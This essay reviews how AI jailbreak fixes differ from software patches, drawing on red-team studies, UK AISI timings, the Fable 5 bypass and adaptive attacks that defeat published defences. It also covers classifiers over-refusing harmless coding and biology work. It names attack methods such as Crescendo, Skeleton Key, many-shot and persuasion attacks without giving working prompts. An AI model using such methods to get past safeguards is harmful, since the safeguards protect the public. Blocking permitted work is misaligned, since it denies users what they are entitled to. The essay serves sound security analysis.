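Anthropic also advertised an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design in this study refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that design was about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. One refusal in 2,000 messages is still low, and some of the refused messages may have been real attacks.

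Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that an automated attack had defeated Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

### How much a jailbroken model can still do

Defenders had some hope that even a successful jailbreak would make the model's answers worse, because a model that has to decode a strange message and disguise its reply has less capacity left for the chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy in Claude Opus 4, which normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions but scored 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another.

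Zhu and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, tested whether the effect persists in stronger models. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that use codes, because the stronger models could read codes that the weaker ones couldn't.

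Performance fell more on difficult reasoning than on recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%.

Multiple-choice tests may understate the damage, because a model that has lost all its ability will still guess some answers correctly. But the researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release. That seems right, and it also changes how to read the older tests, where part of the protection may have come from models being too weak to be useful even when jailbroken.

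### Government testers and the clock

Anthropic designed, ran and graded most of these tests itself. The main outside evidence comes from UK AISI, whose testers measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that its testers found a jailbreak in every system they tried, but that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, about the same ratio.

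Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, not to the models becoming more intelligent. In his comparison, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. If he is right, a company that stops working on its safeguards can't expect a more capable model to make up for it.

UK AISI's time of seven hours can't be compared directly with the 27 hours in Anthropic's bounty programme, because the testers were different. UK AISI's are specialists with their own tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes them using custom software to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. Most criminals would need longer than seven hours, though a hostile government might not.

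According to The Decoder, the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found for GPT-5.5 in 2026, which took six hours, worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't confirm that the final version held because the deployed system it received had a configuration problem.

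Claude Fable 5 may be the first exception to the institute's record. Anthropic says that its own staff, UK AISI, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before its release in June 2026, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account of other people's tests of its own product, but the result is still very different from a success within six hours.

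### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 followed a much narrower jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. The order of 12 June covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

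Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check it.

The company still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic published no such figure for variants of the technique, or for an attacker who had studied the new classifier. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, which fits Anthropic's target of "days to weeks" for strengthening classifiers.

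The fix made the model worse at ordinary work, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Anthropic had already accepted many such false positives. It sets its filters to block requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that wasn't very dangerous. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

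Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker Claude model. People still got an answer, but even someone asking about a blood test got it from a weaker model than the one they had paid for. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In August it reported that about 85% fewer biology questions were being passed to the weaker model.

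Written rules are most useful here because Anthropic could change what the filter blocked by changing a document, without waiting for anyone to supply an attack. It said it had checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but gave no figure. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

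### The subjects these filters leave out

Anthropic built these classifiers to cover weapons capable of mass casualties, and later cyberattacks. It lists fraud, scams and theft from cryptocurrency wallets as outside the scope of the cyber classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects.

The 2024 disclosures covered far more than chemical and biological weapons. They also included insults, election misinformation and self-harm, and a filter for nerve agents would block none of these. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with classifiers against biological weapons, but didn't design them to stop the ordinary harmful advice that the model gave in the many-shot test.

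Extending the method to every subject would be difficult. A chemist can say fairly precisely which steps in making a nerve agent should stay secret, but it is much harder to write a rule that separates a misleading election article from a merely partisan one. False alarms would also add up. Twenty filters that each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of messages would together block 1%.

UK AISI's results show that protection had become uneven by the end of 2025. According to Davies, a jailbreak for biological misuse took his team about five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes.

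## How a behavioural fix differs from a software patch

Most of the measures companies have used against jailbreaks don't work like an ordinary software patch. Yet Microsoft described its 2024 fixes for Crescendo and Skeleton Key partly as "software updates", which many customers would take to mean that the problem was gone.

AI products also get ordinary software patches. Microsoft's security testers found that an AI video-processing system used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file and possibly reached resources inside the company's network. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents the case as a reminder to keep software components up to date, and it is also a useful standard for judging the jailbreak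 fixes.

### Finding the cause

The FFmpeg developers knew which component was faulty and had a better version to replace it with. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when testers find a prompt that gets harmful content out of a model, they have little idea why it worked or which other prompts would do the same.

Researchers have partial explanations for the 2024 attacks, but many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo exploit abilities that users want, so a developer can't simply remove those abilities. Microsoft's testers saw the same problem in the company's Phi-3 models. The larger ones generally followed instructions better, which makes a model more helpful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

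Developers can patch a weakness in a chat product if it is in the code around the model, but not if it is in what the model has learned. For example, a provider could prevent users from forging conversation histories by keeping the history on its own server. The fault that let users receive 128 extra tokens after Anthropic's filter had flagged an answer was also an ordinary software problem.

### Checking the repair

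A tester can check a software patch by uploading the malicious video again and seeing whether the attack still works. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to grade, whereas a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. People also disagree about which answers are harmful.

Checking a behavioural fix therefore takes many tries. If a jailbreak fails on *n* independent tries in a row, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times. A jailbreak that failed 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 6%. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row, and the result would cover only the prompts tested.

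The best-documented recent fix is Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation independently verified Anthropic's claim that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. That is far better evidence than anyone published for the 2024 fixes, but most security teams would reject a software patch that stopped a known attack only 99% of the time.

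### Covering the variants

A patch that removes a flaw stops every attack that depends on it, however the attacker disguises the file. Safety training sometimes generalises just as well. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, and their refusals carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But the company's testers attacked another model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when they asked in text, but often complied when the same kind of instructions were in an image.

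Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, measured how uneven a model's resistance can be. They built a system that uses AI agents to turn a published jailbreak paper into working code, in 28 minutes on average. With it they reproduced 30 attacks, which they ran on ten models using requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o was the only judge. The 30 don't include any of the three attacks that Anthropic and Microsoft disclosed, although five are multi-turn.

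Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average. Six attacks never worked, but one worked 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, had a lower average of 9.1%, and half the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded on 82% of requests. Every attack on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded at least 50% of the time.

An attacker who has all 30 attacks can use the best one, so the 94% matters more to GPT-5.1's security than the average. An attack that scored zero on GPT-5.1 may only need adjusting, because Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its default settings, and the attacks' inventors had mostly reported results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

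Small details of the code also had a large effect on how often the attacks succeeded. On five of the attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they also had the inventors' code. Across all 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates were close to the published ones on average, but individual rates differed by up to 20 percentage points.

The experiment shows that a model's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another, which is a problem for any company that tests its fix on the attack that prompted it. It doesn't directly measure how far a fix extends to variants, because the 30 attacks were separate methods, not versions of one.

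### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who had studied them. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. Some added instructions to the prompt, some retrained the model, some used a separate filter, and some relied on a test that the attacker supposedly didn't know about.

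The researchers adapted general attack methods to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced. Retraining against a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Hiding the test didn't help much either. One defence that did this failed 76% of the time against an attack that used no knowledge of it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

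Most of the 12 defences were for prompt injection, and those results don't transfer directly to Crescendo or Skeleton Key. But two were mainly for jailbreaks, and the adapted attacks succeeded on at least 98% of HarmBench requests against each. One of the two used examples of jailbreaks to write a protective prompt, which is loosely similar to Anthropic's warning against many-shot jailbreaking. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the warning itself, but this result gives reason to doubt that the 2% success rate would hold under one.

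Nasr and colleagues also let their automated attack use each filter's confidence score, which gave it a considerable advantage. Providers can keep that score secret, as Microsoft did with Prompt Shields. But the human competitors often succeeded with limited feedback, so secrecy alone probably isn't enough.

An evaluation of this kind cannot prove that a defence is secure. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best possible result is that skilled people try hard to break the defence and fail. The same is true of most software, but a developer can usually confirm that a particular flaw is gone.

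### Surviving the next version

Software developers keep a patch in the code when they release a new version, and they can add an automatic test that fails if the old flaw returns. They sometimes reintroduce old bugs by accident. But a company that trains a new model has to teach it to refuse all over again, and a change that makes the model more helpful may accidentally weaken those refusals.

Anthropic's Fable models seem to be an example. In a red-team study, a single persuasive message worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives the full results.

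A fairer comparison uses both of the methods that Franco ran at full scale on every model, because the persuasion results alone would suggest that jailbreaks had become 18 times more successful. In the other method, an attacking model keeps rewording the request and pursues the most promising versions. Each method had 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

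| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Repeated rewording | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Repeated rewording, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One persuasive message, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

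On the combined figures, the newer model was about three times as easy to jailbreak. Some of this difference is because Fable 5 often returned nothing, and the study doesn't establish whether the model or a filter in front of it produced those empty replies. When Franco excluded them, most of the difference disappeared for repeated rewording but remained for persuasion.

A more serious difficulty is that Franco changed the attacking model between the two rounds. He used an older Qwen model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then a newer one against Fable 5.1. He argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of both methods by roughly the same proportion, which didn't happen. That argument isn't entirely convincing, because a persuasive message gets one chance with no feedback and may depend more on how well the attacker writes. But the older attacker's persuasion did work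 3% of the time on Opus 4.8, so it wasn't useless, and Fable 5 does seem to have been unusually resistant.

Fable 5.1 is therefore probably a regression on persuasion, though the size of the drop is uncertain. Franco could settle this by attacking Fable 5 again with the newer Qwen model, but he hasn't done so. He also didn't model the filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would lower the success rates for all three models.

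The child safety results show how a fix can hold against one attack and fail against another within the same release. The success rate of repeated rewording fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, but successes with persuasion rose from one to 34, so total successes were almost the same, at 77 and 75. A company that retested only rewording would have missed the rise in successes with persuasion.

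### The cost to harmless users

Many software attacks rely on strange input that no honest user would send, so a developer can reject it with little effect on legitimate use. The FFmpeg update, for example, shouldn't have affected anyone with an ordinary video. But a jailbreaker's request to a model may be identical to an honest user's. A programmer protecting a company's code and a criminal attacking it could both ask a model to find vulnerabilities in the code.

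Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests. Researchers can trigger it too. When Resilient Cyber's author used Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier moved the conversation to Opus 4.8.

Stricter filters might not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the inputs that got past filters didn't look obviously harmful, so a filter could catch them only by flagging many more innocent ones. Software patches can have side effects too, such as stopping a whole system working, but a developer can usually correct a bad patch without bringing back the original flaw. Loosening a filter usually lets some attacks through again.

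### Is a complete fix possible?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that safety training can't be a complete fix. It treats a model as a mixture of two parts, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly.

- *α* is the weight of the bad part before anyone has written a prompt. Safety training makes it small, but the argument assumes that it is never zero.
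- *β* measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart by what they write. A sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in its favour by a factor of about *e*^*β*.
- *ε* is how close the attacker wants the model to get to the bad part's behaviour.

The argument also assumes that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt, that the two parts stay distinguishable as the text grows longer, and that the model itself doesn't change during the conversation. Wolf and colleagues then prove that some prompt will make the model behave almost exactly like its bad part, and that the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

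(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

If *α* is one in a billion, *β* is 5 and *ε* is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. If further training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences. This fits Anthropic's finding that retraining raised the starting point of the many-shot curve without changing its slope.

Wolf and colleagues extended the proof to some common defences. A protective system message forces the attacker to write more, in proportion to the message's length. Generating many answers and sending the user the best-behaved one helps even less. With the same invented numbers, choosing from a thousand answers forces the attacker to write another 1.4 sentences.

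In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also make an attack harder, because the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them. Crescendo may avoid much of this extra writing, since the attacker uses each question to get a reply that brings the conversation closer to the forbidden subject.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, including that a model's behaviour divides neatly into a good part and a bad part. A real model's behaviour may not, and Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such parts from one. Instead, they trained a version of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. On agreeableness, one of two traits they tested, the original model became disagreeable after about three sentences from the stand-in, much as the theory predicted. But being disagreeable is much easier than giving correct instructions for a nerve agent. The theorem covers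 only the behaviour shown in the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee that a jailbroken model would supply a long and accurate recipe.

Wolf and colleagues also found that *β* was about five times higher in a model with safety training than in one without it. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt. Their caution is sensible given how few models they tested.

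This particular theorem doesn't apply to filters outside the model, because its formula doesn't cover a system that can decline to answer. A system that picks the best of a thousand answers still has to send one of them, even if all of them are bad, while an output filter can send nothing.

But filters may have limits too. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The newsletter explains that people can phrase a request in infinitely many ways, which finite rules can't cover. As stated, this explanation isn't enough, because a single rule can cover infinitely many phrasings. For example, a filter that blocks every message would stop all attacks. Any real limit must apply to filters that still let people use the model, so the problem is again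 how much filters disrupt harmless users.

### Making attacks more expensive

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that technical means cannot guarantee a model's safety, citing Wolf's theorem as one reason. But they think it is a mistake to demand a perfect defence, because the practical aim of computer security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

This is a good reply to the theorem, which establishes that a jailbreaking prompt exists but not that an attacker can find it with little effort. It is also a partial reply to Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attackers a large amount of computing power and weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can beat it by running a cluster of processors for a day. That standard is reasonable for a bank's encryption but stricter than necessary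 for a chatbot's refusal to write insults. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against less sophisticated attackers.

On this view, it is a real gain that the time UK AISI needed to find a biological jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours, even though its testers still succeeded. Microsoft makes its own models harder to jailbreak through what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. Testers attack a model, developers fix what they find, and the testers attack again, until the model resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models this way. Repeating the tests matters because a fix can introduce new weaknesses, as a test of persuasion on Fable 5.1 might have revealed before its release.

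Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will become much harder to exploit, as buffer overflows have. A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. Such flaws were a constant problem in the early 2000s. Developers never eliminated them, but made them much harder to exploit with several layers of protection and safer design. The comparison may be too optimistic, because some programming languages now prevent most buffer overflows automatically, and nobody has an equivalent for requests in ordinary English.

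Copying also weakens the argument that a fix helps by making jailbreaks harder to find. The first person to find a jailbreak may spend weeks on it, but everyone after that can paste it from a forum. Microsoft's testers observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate online much more widely than the technical kind researchers often study. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects a product for long only if the provider also notices new ones and blocks them quickly.

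Getting a model to help with many ordinary harms still takes little effort. In Franco's tests, an uncensored model carried out all the attacks without human help. When repeated rewording worked on either Fable model, it worked at the first step more than half the time. In January 2025, months after Microsoft had announced its fixes, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that jailbreaking most models took little effort, and they named Skeleton Key and Crescendo among the simple methods that worked on a wide range of models. Microsoft's own testers evidently didn't regard either attack as solved, though their remark doesn't show that Copilot was still vulnerable.

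### How companies classify jailbreak reports

In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings for software flaws to AI systems. Under the current version, Microsoft rates an attack mainly by its effect on security. A flaw that lets someone make an AI assistant hand over another user's data is "critical" if that user doesn't have to click anything and "important" if they do.

Microsoft gives no severity rating to "content-related issues", which include jailbreaks that produce a bomb recipe. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, so a report of nerve agent instructions and a report of swearing would both be "in scope". It considers factors such as how detailed the answer is and whether the information is already available. The content categories include weapons, self-harm, election misinformation and offensive language, so most of what the 2024 attacks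 produced could qualify.

This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's statement in June 2024 that a jailbreak's severity depended on which guardrail it got past. That principle would justify a severity scale for content too. The practical obstacle may be that people disagree about how harmful an answer is, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe.

The ratings also affect what researchers earn. In December 2024, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a critical flaw that let an attacker manipulate an AI system's answers and up to $12,000 for an important one, but nothing for a moderate or low one. Microsoft had rated Mindgard's method of evading Prompt Shields as moderate, so someone who found a similar weakness would have had little financial reason to report it under that scheme.

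Classification also affects what customers learn. Microsoft commits to providing security updates and guidance for reported Windows flaws, and it makes a similar commitment for security flaws in AI systems. On its page on AI classifications, it makes no such promise for content problems and sets no rule for announcing when a fix is complete. Companies can check whether they have installed a particular Windows update, but they have no comparable way to check whether the Copilot they use has the fix for Crescendo.

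Other AI vendors face the same difficulty. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often differ from the threats that traditional security processes were designed for, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

Anthropic has proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber lists four criteria:

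- how much the jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

Under the proposed scoring, Skeleton Key would probably have scored highly in 2024 for working across many subjects, taking only a short conversation and being public. It might have scored low for how much it helped with dangerous work, because models at the time offered less of that help. Separate scores would be an improvement on a single label such as "jailbroken", which hides that difference.

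Resilient Cyber warns against relying too heavily on such scores. The proposal borrows from CVSS, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines because they don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system is. The newsletter also questions whether AI companies should control a scheme that rates their own products.

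The four criteria also apply only to the jailbreak, not to the fix, so a company could publish a score for Crescendo without reporting whether the attack still worked.
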